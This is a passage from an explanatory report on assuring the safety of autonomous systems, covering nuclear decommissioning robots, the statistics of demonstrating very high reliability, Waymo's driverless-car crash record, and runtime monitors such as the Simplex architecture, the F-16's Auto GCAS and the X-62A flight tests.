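A lot of evidence was also missing. Nobody had finished the later stages of SACE for the glovebox, analysed two arms working together autonomously, or shown how well the vision software performs on highly radioactive waste. Existing guidance on nuclear safety cases mainly covers whole sites and facilities, and Mulvana and colleagues found some incompatibilities between their approach and current licence conditions.

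People who want to deploy sooner would probably start with the remotely controlled arms, which take workers' hands out of the box but leave the decisions to a person. They could fairly ask whether a box of low-activity samples justifies twice the usual safety effort. Advocates of full assurance would reject the current autonomous version because its hazard list relies on peer review and its learned component has no reliability figure. The sandbox group essentially recommended confinement. Their argument is convincing for a breach of the box, but for sorting mistakes it depends on detectors that still have to be specified.

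### A robot in a fuel pond

Spent nuclear fuel can sit for years in ponds, under more than 10 metres of water. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) presents a safety case for an imagined robot that surveys such a pond to help with the clean-up. The robot is loosely modelled on a real one called Lilypad. ONR and Sellafield commented on the safety case.

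The safety cases built on *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, Fisher and colleagues, 2021), three of whose six authors worked at ONR. Under these principles, a learned image classifier should not drive motors directly, but should act through a "governor" that engineers can analyse more easily. Developers should at first rely on existing physical barriers as the last line of defence, keep remote control as a backup, and avoid learning in service unless it is absolutely necessary.

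The top claim in Anderson and Dennis's case is that the robot is adequately safe for its task. Six things support it:

- A study of the alternatives justifies the choice of this robot.
- Engineers have identified and analysed the hazards.
- They have derived safety requirements from those hazards.
- The design meets the requirements.
- The operator will use the robot within a safety management system.
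- The robot complies with standards and established good practice.

Anderson and Dennis then develop the claim about the design for a single hazard, a collision with the pond or its contents. Based on experience of this kind of environment, they estimate that the resulting radiation dose would be less than 2 mSv. They think the same measures would be adequate for doses up to 20 mSv, the annual legal limit for a worker. Most of the remaining argument depends on the dose estimate, which a real operator would have to establish for its own pond.

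They offer two ways to control the hazard. In the first, flexible whiskers surround the robot. When one touches something, it presses a small switch, which opens a relay and cuts the power to the propellers. The robot's AI is not involved. Engineers can test the switches and relay thoroughly and state how often they fail. Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that an operator could use this method now.

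The robot will still coast a little after losing power. Its kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so a fixed speed limit could contribute as much to the safety case as the whiskers.

The second method lets the robot steer away instead of stopping. It uses two detectors, the learned image classifier and a separate collision sensor based on ultrasound or laser ranging. If either detects an obstacle, a controller follows written rules to choose an evasive move. The safety case relies only on the collision sensor's detection rate, which the robot would still achieve if the classifier missed every obstacle. A working classifier can catch a few more obstacles, though it can also cause needless swerves.

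| Part of the robot | What it does | Role in the safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Learned image classifier | Recognises what is in view | No credit |
| Any learned parts of the route planner | Help choose where to go | No credit |
| Whiskers, switches and relay | Cut propeller power on contact | Carry the first method |
| Separate collision sensor | Detects obstacles | Carries part of the second method |
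| Rule-based controller | Chooses an evasive move | Carries part of the second method |
| Conventional motion control | Turns the chosen move into motion | Carries part of the second method |

The rule-based controller is also a form of AI, but people wrote its rules and can read them. Software tools can explore the situations in which the rules apply and check that the controller never picks a forbidden action. Anderson and Dennis concede that suitable tools are not ready. The leading framework is academic software that depends on the Java programming language, and a safety function would need something more dependable. They also know of no tool that can both check the program itself and prove that it will react in time. A separate timer could stop the robot if the controller took too long. They expect the second method to be feasible in the medium term if somebody develops the tools.

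### What the pond robot gives up

With whiskers alone, the robot loses much of the benefit of its intelligence, because it can't steer round an obstacle at the last moment or back away from one. It may also get stuck if a whisker keeps pressing against a fuel rack, because the propellers would have no power to pull it clear. The designers would presumably need an override or a tether. Anderson and Dennis list a robot that nobody can retrieve as a separate hazard, and a guard that often stops the robot could make that hazard worse. They want at least a minimal claim that the whiskers will not trip too often, since frequent stops would wear out the parts and might tempt staff to disable the whiskers. The rest of the robot must therefore work well enough to avoid frequent stops, even though the safety case doesn't rely on its learned components.

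The safety case also leaves out documents that a real one would include. Anderson and Dennis assume that a study has already found an autonomous robot to be necessary, an assumption that Mulvana and colleagues learned to distrust. They mention splashes from the propellers and a hydrogen explosion at the water's surface but do not analyse either. They meant the case as a starting point for discussion among operators, regulators, companies and academics. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a later discussion of this sort, held in Manchester in September 2024. Six regulatory and assurance bodies from different sectors considered the evidence that autonomous inspection robots would need.

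The three positions differ less on this robot than on the glovebox. Supporters of early use would fit the whiskers and start surveying, since the likely dose from a collision is small. For those who favour confinement, the robot is about as clear an example of their approach as they could find. Even an advocate of full assurance might accept the first method once an operator had dealt with the other hazards, because the equipment that prevents a serious collision is simple enough to prove. The three groups would disagree about the second method, where supporters of early use might want to try the rule-based controller before the tools to verify it exist.

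### Robots in working gloveboxes

Sellafield has since used a robot arm in gloveboxes for a much less ambitious project. Nuclear Engineering International's *Robotic arm passes glovebox test at Sellafield* reports that the arm was used on a redundant glovebox in November 2024. Staff controlled it remotely as it moved equipment, took swabs, cleaned surfaces and scanned for radiation. AtkinsRéalis, which supplied the arm and led the work on its safety case, reports that the containment stayed intact throughout. According to *RrOBO world first demonstrates the future of nuclear clean up*, months of design and off-site testing came first. The safety case could rely on a person to decide where the arm went, so it is of little help in predicting how a regulator would treat an arm that chose its own movements.

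A more ambitious project, Auto-SAS, would sort and separate radioactive waste remotely and autonomously. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body responsible for cleaning up Britain's old nuclear sites, has committed up to £9.5 million over four years to develop it and announced it as the first use of such technology on a nuclear site. To run the system on real waste, the operator will still need a safety case that settles the questions the glovebox exercises left open, including how to show that the list of hazards is complete.

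## How much safety testing can demonstrate

Supporters of full assurance and supporters of earlier use disagree about whether anyone can gather enough evidence before a system is deployed. If a few months on a test rig can show that a robot arm is safe, the operator has little excuse for skipping them. But a regulator who requires that evidence first will never approve the arm if only years of real work can provide it. Which case applies depends mostly on how rare failures must be, and much of the answer can be worked out with fairly simple arithmetic.

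### The failure-free test rule

Suppose a sorting arm has an unknown probability *p* of making a dangerous grip on any one pick. The chance that it makes *n* picks in a row without a dangerous grip is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An engineer who wants to show that *p* is below some limit can set a test so long that an arm exactly at the limit would get through it only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

An arm that passes is then better than the limit "with 95% confidence". Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). The top of the fraction is about −3, and for small *p* the bottom is very close to −*p*, so

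*n* ≈ 3/*p*

To show that dangerous grips happen less than once in 10,000 picks, the arm has to make about 30,000 picks without one. In a plant where it makes 20 picks a day, that takes about four years.

| Limit on dangerous grips | Picks without a dangerous grip | Time at 20 picks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 4 years |
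| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 41 years |

Even a good arm can easily fail the test. An arm that fails once in 30,000 picks is three times better than the 1-in-10,000 limit, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 picks without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would have to be nearly 60 times better than the limit. If the testers decide in advance to allow one dangerous grip, they need about 47,000 picks instead of 30,000.

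### What the rule assumes

Testers don't have to work at the plant's pace. A rig that made a pick every 30 seconds, day and night, would reach 30,000 picks in about ten days. But the rule assumes that the picks are independent, that they represent the real work, and that the arm doesn't change during the test.

Picks are independent if the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the next. Suppose the testers build 300 heaps and take 100 picks from each. All the picks from one heap have the same lighting, the same dust on the lens and many of the same objects. In the worst case, the testers have only 300 independent results, which support a limit of 1 in 100 rather than the 1 in 10,000 that 30,000 independent picks would support.

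*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) calculates how much doubts about the independence of tests matter. At the start of a test they make almost no difference. As successes accumulate, an assessor who assumes independence becomes nearly certain that the system is good enough, while a sceptical assessor's confidence rises more slowly, peaks and then falls towards zero. It falls because even a very good robot arm should fail eventually, so after an enormous number of successes the sceptic starts to suspect that the tests were all much alike. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that confidence does not fall in this way if the system might have no faults, because a faultless system would also never fail. That possibility is realistic for a simple reactor shutdown system, but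 hardly for a neural network that chooses grasps.

Test picks that represent real use are at least as hard to arrange. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that the same program can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to use a result from one environment to predict reliability in another. If an arm has sorted 30,000 clean pipes under bright lamps, those picks are very little evidence of how reliably it will sort greasy hoses in the dark.

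Someone also has to recognise a dangerous grip. If the arm weakens a canister without breaking it, the testers may record a success.

### Every update restarts the count

Once the developers retrain the arm's vision software, the arm is a different system from the one they tested. At 20 picks a day, yearly retraining gives each version about 7,300 picks, enough to support a limit of about 1 in 2,400. Monthly retraining gives each version about 600, enough to support a limit of 1 in 200. After four years the arm may have made nearly 30,000 picks without a dangerous grip, but no version will have made anywhere near enough to support a limit of 1 in 10,000.

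Repairs cause the same problem in ordinary software. Littlewood and Strigini note that most models of software testing assume that repairs work, although a bad one could make a program worse by any amount. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* describes a similar practice in the assessment of reactor protection systems, where a failure during testing means fixing the system and starting a new series of tests.

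*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2026) uses evidence of safe operation before a change to support a safety claim about the system afterwards, assuming that the change is an improvement. For a retrained network, that assumption is nearly as hard to defend as the claim it supports, because nobody can predict the side effects of retraining.

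Updates weaken the argument for learning from use. An operator who updates a robot arm each month based on experience will probably improve it, but will have less evidence about the current version because the earlier experience came from previous ones.

### Why very high reliability is out of reach

Aviation's best-known requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flying hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

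*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours between failures, so testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years, and a single failure would give only a crude estimate of the system's reliability.

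Butler and Finelli then asked whether finding and fixing bugs would bring a program to the required failure rate sooner. In an earlier experiment, researchers had removed bugs from a program one at a time and measured its failure rate after each repair. Butler and Finelli assumed that the rate would keep falling just as steeply. Even so, the program would need 23 repairs, and finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

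Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in the testing of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. Bugs that cause frequent failures appear early, so the remaining bugs cause failures rarely, and fixing each one improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

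They also calculated that an observer who starts with no opinion about a system, and sees it run for some period without a failure, should expect only an even chance of another failure-free period as long. After an arm has made 30,000 safe picks, for example, this observer should give it a 50% chance of making the next 30,000 safely. This agrees with the failure-free rule, because an arm can average well below 1 dangerous grip in 10,000 picks and still make one in the next 30,000.

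A good development process adds less assurance than one might hope. If a company has used the same method on ten projects and every product turned out to be ultra-reliable, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will be too. That leaves a 1 in 12 chance that it won't be, which is very large compared with a claimed failure probability of 1 in a billion.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back after two decades in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and thought their basic message still held. But they objected to being cited for a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so the doubt was now about the simulator and whatever decides whether each answer is right.

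Simulation helps most with systems that act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years of testing shrink to 1.32 years. They warned that slow systems usually take longer to test as well. A reactor's protection system, which may wait years for a real demand, could benefit, but its reliability targets are also strict. Littlewood and Strigini give a limit of 1 failure in 10 million demands for the system at Sizewell B in Suffolk, and 1 in a billion for its proposed successor, the UK EPR. By the failure-free rule, the stricter limit raised the number of tests the system must pass without a failure from 30 million to 3 billion.

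According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, its strictest level, but also recognises that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way.

### 275 million miles

Testing driverless cars presents the same difficulty because fatal crashes are rare. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied the failure-free rule to these cars. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

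Showing that the cars are slightly safer than people takes far more driving. By a rough calculation, a fleet that caused 20% fewer deaths would need to drive about 5 billion miles to distinguish the difference from chance, and one that caused 10% fewer would need about 22 billion. Kalra and Groves's proposal to release cars once they are 10% safer therefore can't depend on counting deaths. Regulators would have to use injuries and other more common events, and assume deaths follow the same pattern.

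### Permission for a limited next step

All these calculations treat the test as the only evidence, but engineers usually know something else about a system, such as how simple it is or how a similar one has behaved. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) contrasts RAND's method with a Bayesian one, in which an assessor starts with a degree of belief in each possible failure rate and revises those beliefs as results come in. But nobody can honestly state a degree of belief in every possible rate. An assessor may be able to justify being 80% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but not explain how that 80% divides among the lower rates.

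Conservative Bayesian inference, developed by Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others, deals with this by having the assessor state only what the evidence supports. The method then uses whichever set of beliefs consistent with those statements gives the most pessimistic prediction.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) uses the method for robots with little or no failure data. One of its examples is an assessor who is 80% confident that a robot will never fail catastrophically in a particular unsafe state. Suppose that robot then works for a year without such a failure. The chance that it also gets through the next period is at least the smallest value of

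[*θ* + (1 − *θ*)*x*ᵏ⁺¹] / [*θ* + (1 − *θ*)*x*]

Here *θ* is the 80% prior confidence, *k* is the length of the next period in years, and *x* is the chance that a faulty robot would have survived the first year. Nobody knows *x*, so the method uses the value that gives the worst result.

| Next period | Chance of no failure, with no prior opinion | Worst-case chance of no failure, with 80% prior confidence |
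|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a year | 91% | 99.2% |
| One year | 50% | 94.4% |
| Ten years | 9% | 85.0% |

A year of safe operation supports permission to run the robot for a few more weeks, but not indefinitely. If those weeks go well, the next permission can be a little longer. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity*, Bishop and colleagues call this kind of policy "confidence bootstrapping". It keeps the risk small early on, when there is little evidence. This is a better argument for early use than the general claim that machines improve with experience, because a regulator can check a number before each extension.

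The acceptable chance of failure depends on how much harm the failure would do. A 0.8% chance of failure in five weeks might be tolerable if the failure means a jammed gripper, but not if it means a fire that spreads contamination.

Most of the reassurance in the table also comes from the 80%, so someone has to justify it. An engineer could perhaps justify it from the design for a relay that cuts the power to a propeller. Nobody could defend 80% confidence that a learned component will never fail, and a weaker claim that its failure rate is low gives weaker predictions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* gives a formula that shows how doubts about the tests also limit confidence. Under this formula, an assessor who is 80% confident that a system is faultless, but sees a 10% chance of a harmful kind of dependence between the tests, cannot become more than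 89% confident that it meets a limit of 1 in 10,000, however long the testing goes on. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) later extended the method to worst-case predictions across a collection of possible analyses.

### Waymo's record

The largest public record of AI doing a safety-critical job without a person at the controls comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas:

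| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The percentages imply that Waymo's cars were in 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had about 58.

The newest peer-reviewed study, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covers Waymo's first 56.7 million miles. Waymo's main safety papers all use the company's data, and most of their authors work with the company, but the crash reports are public and other researchers can repeat the analysis. According to Waymo's summary, crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 92% and injury crashes at intersections by 96%. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* gives the reduction in suspected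 serious injuries as 85%.

Waymo's figures for single cities show how little a small driving record can establish. In Atlanta, Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, meaning it had none, but it had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would be expected to have about two serious crashes over that distance, and a fleet with the same crash rate would have about a 15% chance of having none.

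### Doubts about the human benchmark

Waymo's comparison with human drivers depends on how many crashes people would have had on the same miles, which nobody can observe directly. Waymo estimates this number from police records in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It lacks mileage data detailed enough to adjust for the time of day, although late-night driving is more dangerous.

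The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as old cars. They belong in a measure of the effect on today's roads, but they make the benchmark easier to beat than the "careful and competent" driver in British law. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes two comparisons that partly address this. Chen and Shladover included human Uber drivers in a 2024 study of crash rates in San Francisco. A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles found 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims than for one of its benchmarks, newer cars with modern driver aids. The reinsurer Swiss Re led that research with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent.

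Waymo raises its benchmark for human drivers' injury crashes to allow for an estimated 32% that are never reported to police. That estimate is national and may not fit the cities where Waymo operates. Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. In September 2026, Waymo called it "unequivocal" that at least 841 people had avoided injury, but it gets that number by subtracting its actual crashes from the adjusted benchmark. Without the adjustment, the number would be a little over 500.

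Waymo's cars also drive without passengers some of the time, which makes the injury figures look slightly better. This can't explain much of the drop in injuries, because airbag deployments fell by the same percentage. The count also leaves out crashes that a Waymo car may have helped cause without being hit, since police data leave out such vehicles too.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the mileage problem by comparing the types of crashes driverless cars and human drivers have, rather than how often they crash. Its results for intersection and single-vehicle crashes are in the same direction as those of Kusano and colleagues, but this method can't show that driverless cars crash less overall.

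None of these objections seems large enough to reverse the result. For Waymo's advantage to disappear, the human benchmark would have to be more than five times too high for injury crashes and nearly twenty times too high for serious crashes. The limits on where the result applies matter more. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo drives only on urban roads it has mapped in advance, and its current cities get no appreciable snow. The record therefore supports claims about safety on those roads, but very little about safety on mountain roads in winter.

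### What it shows about deaths

Waymo has now driven almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but that distance would be enough to show that its death rate is no higher than their benchmark only if nobody had died. With one death the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and with two to nearly 580 million. The benchmark was also a national average that included freeways and country roads.

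*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a fatal crash rate for American drivers of about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had three or four fatal crashes over the total distance Waymo has driven, too few for a reliable comparison. Waymo gave this as its reason for not reporting fatal crashes separately in its data through March 2026, which counted them among serious crashes.

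There is some indirect evidence about deaths. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of each driver in turn. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because people caused all of these crashes, the simulation could not reveal new kinds of crash that only a machine would cause. The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, but this has not yet been measured.

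Waymo's record also combines results from many versions of its software and hardware, because dividing them up would leave too little data on each. But the fleet is large enough to gather new data quickly after an update. Between April and June 2026, the cars drove another 50.7 million miles. The published totals imply that they had no serious crashes in that time, while human drivers would have had about eight, although police reports on the latest crashes may still be missing. The most recent versions therefore have a respectable record of their own on serious injuries, if not on deaths.

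Waymo decides whether a new version is safe enough to release by using a safety case built on tests, and uses its crash record only as a later check. Even the company with the most operating experience therefore has to argue from incomplete evidence before each release, as supporters of full assurance would expect.

### Why nuclear robots will never have such numbers

Three sorting arms, each making 20 picks a day, would together make about 22,000 picks a year. They would need nearly 14 years to demonstrate a rate of no more than 1 dangerous grip in 100,000 picks, provided that all three were identical, nobody retrained them, and the waste stayed similar throughout. The last condition would not hold at old nuclear sites, because each silo holds different waste.

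The accidents that matter most to the neighbours are rarer still. To show that an arm has less than a 1-in-10,000 chance a year of causing a major release, an operator would need to run one arm for about 30,000 years, or three arms for 10,000 years, without such a release. Neither a test rig nor early use can supply that evidence.

Testing before use is practical for ordinary mistakes, such as dropped tools and jammed grippers, and an operator has no good reason to skip it. For the worst accidents, counting failures cannot provide evidence for either position. Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that no solution existed for such cases. In 2011 they wrote that a society can instead use the system with limited confidence, leave it unused, or accept a less strict requirement for its early years. They wanted people to make that last choice openly, as a political decision about acceptable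 risk, rather than disguise it by stretching the technical evidence.

Designers can also set a less demanding reliability target for each part. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests* mentions a safety system whose software had a modest target of 1 failure in 1,000 demands, because it had a hardwired backup with a stricter target. A force limiter on the sorting arm could also have a target of 1 in 1,000. A rig that tested it every 20 seconds would complete the 3,000 demands in about 17 hours, and the developers could retrain the arm without changing the limiter. Updates would still matter, however. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* notes that when a learned component changes, so do the failures that its safety system has to handle. The rig should therefore test the limiter against every force the arm's motors can produce, not only the forces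 from bad grips that the current software makes.

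## Whether automatic monitors can keep AI safe and still useful

A force limiter works the same way wherever the arm is, so engineers can test it in a day. But much of the harm a sorting arm could do depends on how fast it is moving and what is nearby, and a fixed limit has to be strict enough for the most dangerous place in the cell. If half a metre per second is the safe speed beside a drum, the arm has to move that slowly across empty floor too. A runtime monitor can adjust the limit as conditions change.

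Good monitors might therefore confine the AI without making it much less capable. Or they might just shift the difficulty from the AI to the safeguards, because someone then has to show that the monitor, its sensors and whatever takes over from the AI will all work.

### What a monitor can watch

Adelard sorts monitors by what they check. An environment monitor checks whether the AI can handle its surroundings and inputs. In the sorting cell, it could be a light meter that stops the arm when the lamps dim. A health monitor checks the AI's internal state for signs of trouble, such as a low confidence score for a grasp. A behaviour monitor checks the AI's outputs and would block a command to swing the arm into a wall.

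Behaviour monitors are the easiest to make independent, because a program can check speed and position without any information about how the AI chose them. Health monitors are the hardest, because the confidence score usually comes from the same network as the grasp, so one fault can spoil both. Adelard also warns against treating the score as a probability. The difficulty varies for environment monitors, since a light meter is simple but no existing instrument measures whether a heap resembles the training data.

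Adelard then describes where the monitors should intervene. The system stays safe in the *safe region*, and the AI does its job properly in the *effective region*. The *operating envelope*, the conditions in which the operator expects to use the system, should lie inside both.

Suppose a lamp fails while the arm is moving slowly, far from any drum. The arm has left the effective region and may miss things, but it is still safe, so the monitor can wait a moment to see whether the light comes back. If the arm instead moves quickly towards a drum in perfect light, it may be doing its job well, but it is unsafe and the monitor has to stop it at once.

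Engineers can set the boundary of the safe region from the hazard analysis. The effective region comes from the supplier's tests, and for a learned component it has no clear boundary and may contain conditions where the component performs badly. A monitor can therefore guard against dangerous movement with some confidence, but only roughly against poor task performance.

### Switching while there is still time

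The best-known design for such a monitor is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed. It has a capable controller that nobody has verified, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches control between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on dangerous equipment. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

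The trusted controller doesn't have to do the AI's job, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out. In the sorting cell, it might only brake and hold still.

The monitor has to hand over to the trusted controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer brake in time to avoid the wall.

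Engineers can calculate in advance every situation from which the trusted controller could recover, though for a complicated machine this calculation usually has to be conservative. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the recovery repeatedly during use, which works better with moving objects but becomes less accurate the further ahead the simulation runs. Engineers call the general approach *runtime assurance*. ASTM International, a standards body, has a standard practice, F3269, for using it to bound complex aircraft functions.

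Hobbs and colleagues note that the guarantee holds whatever the capable controller does, so engineers don't need to verify the safeguard again when that controller changes. As with the force limiter, this is true only if the engineers have checked the safeguard against everything the machine can do, not just the mistakes the current AI makes.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, explain that the capable controller has only as much freedom as the proven recovery region allows. If engineers can prove recovery from only half of the situations where it would succeed, the AI has to stay out of the other half. Jäger and colleagues restore some of this freedom by using several trusted controllers and calculating the recovery region for current conditions. Their robot stayed safe when they injected faults, and their system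 also successfully guarded a learned controller.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional design, the trusted controller stays in charge permanently after a switch, so a single needless switch ends the AI's work. Their own design lets control return to the AI and retrains it after a mistake. A monitor that hands control back too readily may switch repeatedly between the two controllers and wear out the machinery.

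### What a faster monitor buys

Imagine the arm moving towards a drum half a metre away. When the monitor detects the danger, the arm keeps going at full speed until the brakes come on, then slows to a halt:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking)

The highest safe speed is the one at which the stopping distance is exactly half a metre.

| Reaction time | Braking | Highest safe speed |
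|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 0.73 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 0.83 m/s |
| 0.2 s | 2 m/s² | 1.07 m/s |
| 0.2 s | 4 m/s² | 1.35 m/s |

With the weaker brakes, cutting the monitor's reaction time from 0.5 to 0.2 seconds lets the arm move almost 50% faster. The AI is unchanged and the drum is just as safe, so the better control has made the system more capable. Stronger brakes help much less if the monitor is slow. The monitor can also allow higher speeds farther from the drum. At two metres, with the faster monitor and the weaker brakes, the limit rises to about 2.5 m/s.

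This is the best argument that confinement can ease the trade-off instead of just moving it. But the operator now has to show that the numbers in the table are correct. If the sensors misjudge the drum's position by 5 cm, the safe speed falls from 1.07 to 1.0 m/s. If wear has reduced the braking from 2 to 1.5 m/s², an arm that starts at 1.07 m/s will still be moving at about 0.5 m/s when it reaches the drum. People can settle these ordinary engineering questions with a stopwatch and a worn set of brakes, without having to understand a neural network.

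### The F-16 that pulls itself up

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

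The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the path its recovery manoeuvre would take and starts the manoeuvre when further delay would make that path meet the ground. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from F-16 maker Lockheed Martin, gives totals of 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. AFRL also reports that 75% of F-16 deaths come from flying a working aircraft into the ground, and that the system can prevent 98% of these.

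Its designers ranked preventing collisions last among their main requirements, behind doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot had told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground and pulled out when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery counts as nuisance-free only if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it could work. By then, an alert pilot would already have acted.

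Waiting that long leaves little room for error. Edwards Air Force Base, where the Air Force tests aircraft, says that engineers have adjusted the predictions and altitude buffers since 2010 to increase protection and reduce nuisance activations. The counts of aircraft saved do not measure how many nuisance activations remain.

The record is strong evidence that a simple monitor can protect a system nobody can fully specify, in this case a human pilot. It is weaker evidence for AI that makes frequent mistakes, because trained pilots very rarely fly into the ground and the monitor has had to save an aircraft about once a year. The monitor also does nothing during landing, refuelling or flight at very low speeds, and the pilot can turn it off. A nuclear operator could hardly rely on a monitor with these gaps unless something else covered them.

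### Learned controllers in the air

The Air Force has also let AI fly the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 modified for testing new flight controls. Machine-learning agents controlled it in 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Edwards Air Force Base reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across those flights. In mock dogfights with a crewed F-16, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

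That pace would have been impossible if every change had required fresh proof that the AI was reliable. Instead, the team relied on safeguards around the AI. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that two pilots were aboard during the flights leading up to the dogfights. Breaking Defense describes safety algorithms and fail-safes, and cites a video in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, says the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. After the first flights, DARPA (2023) reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. The flights are good evidence that safeguards allow quick and fairly safe experiments. But because there were so few flights and people were ready to take over, they don't establish how often the AI would have caused an accident alone.

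*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) describes a more careful plan in its hazard analysis for a hypothetical flight test, in which a neural network would steer a jet into formation. A monitor would keep the jet inside a permitted area and away from the lead aircraft. A safety pilot would watch, and the test aircraft's own safety trips would provide a further backup. The testers would also try the monitor with a scripted controller, so they could choose the commands it had to handle.

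*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of monitor on the X-62A, one that gradually blends the pilot's commands with a safe manoeuvre as the aircraft approaches a limit. In 14 tests over five flights, it kept the aircraft within limits on altitude, g-force and location, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. By the failure-free rule, 14 successes alone show only that the system fails less than about 19% of the time, so most of the confidence has to come from the mathematics and from how well the team's model matches the real aircraft. These tests also had a human pilot. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a related method to an X-62A flown by a neural network, but only in simulation.

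### What a safety filter costs a robot arm

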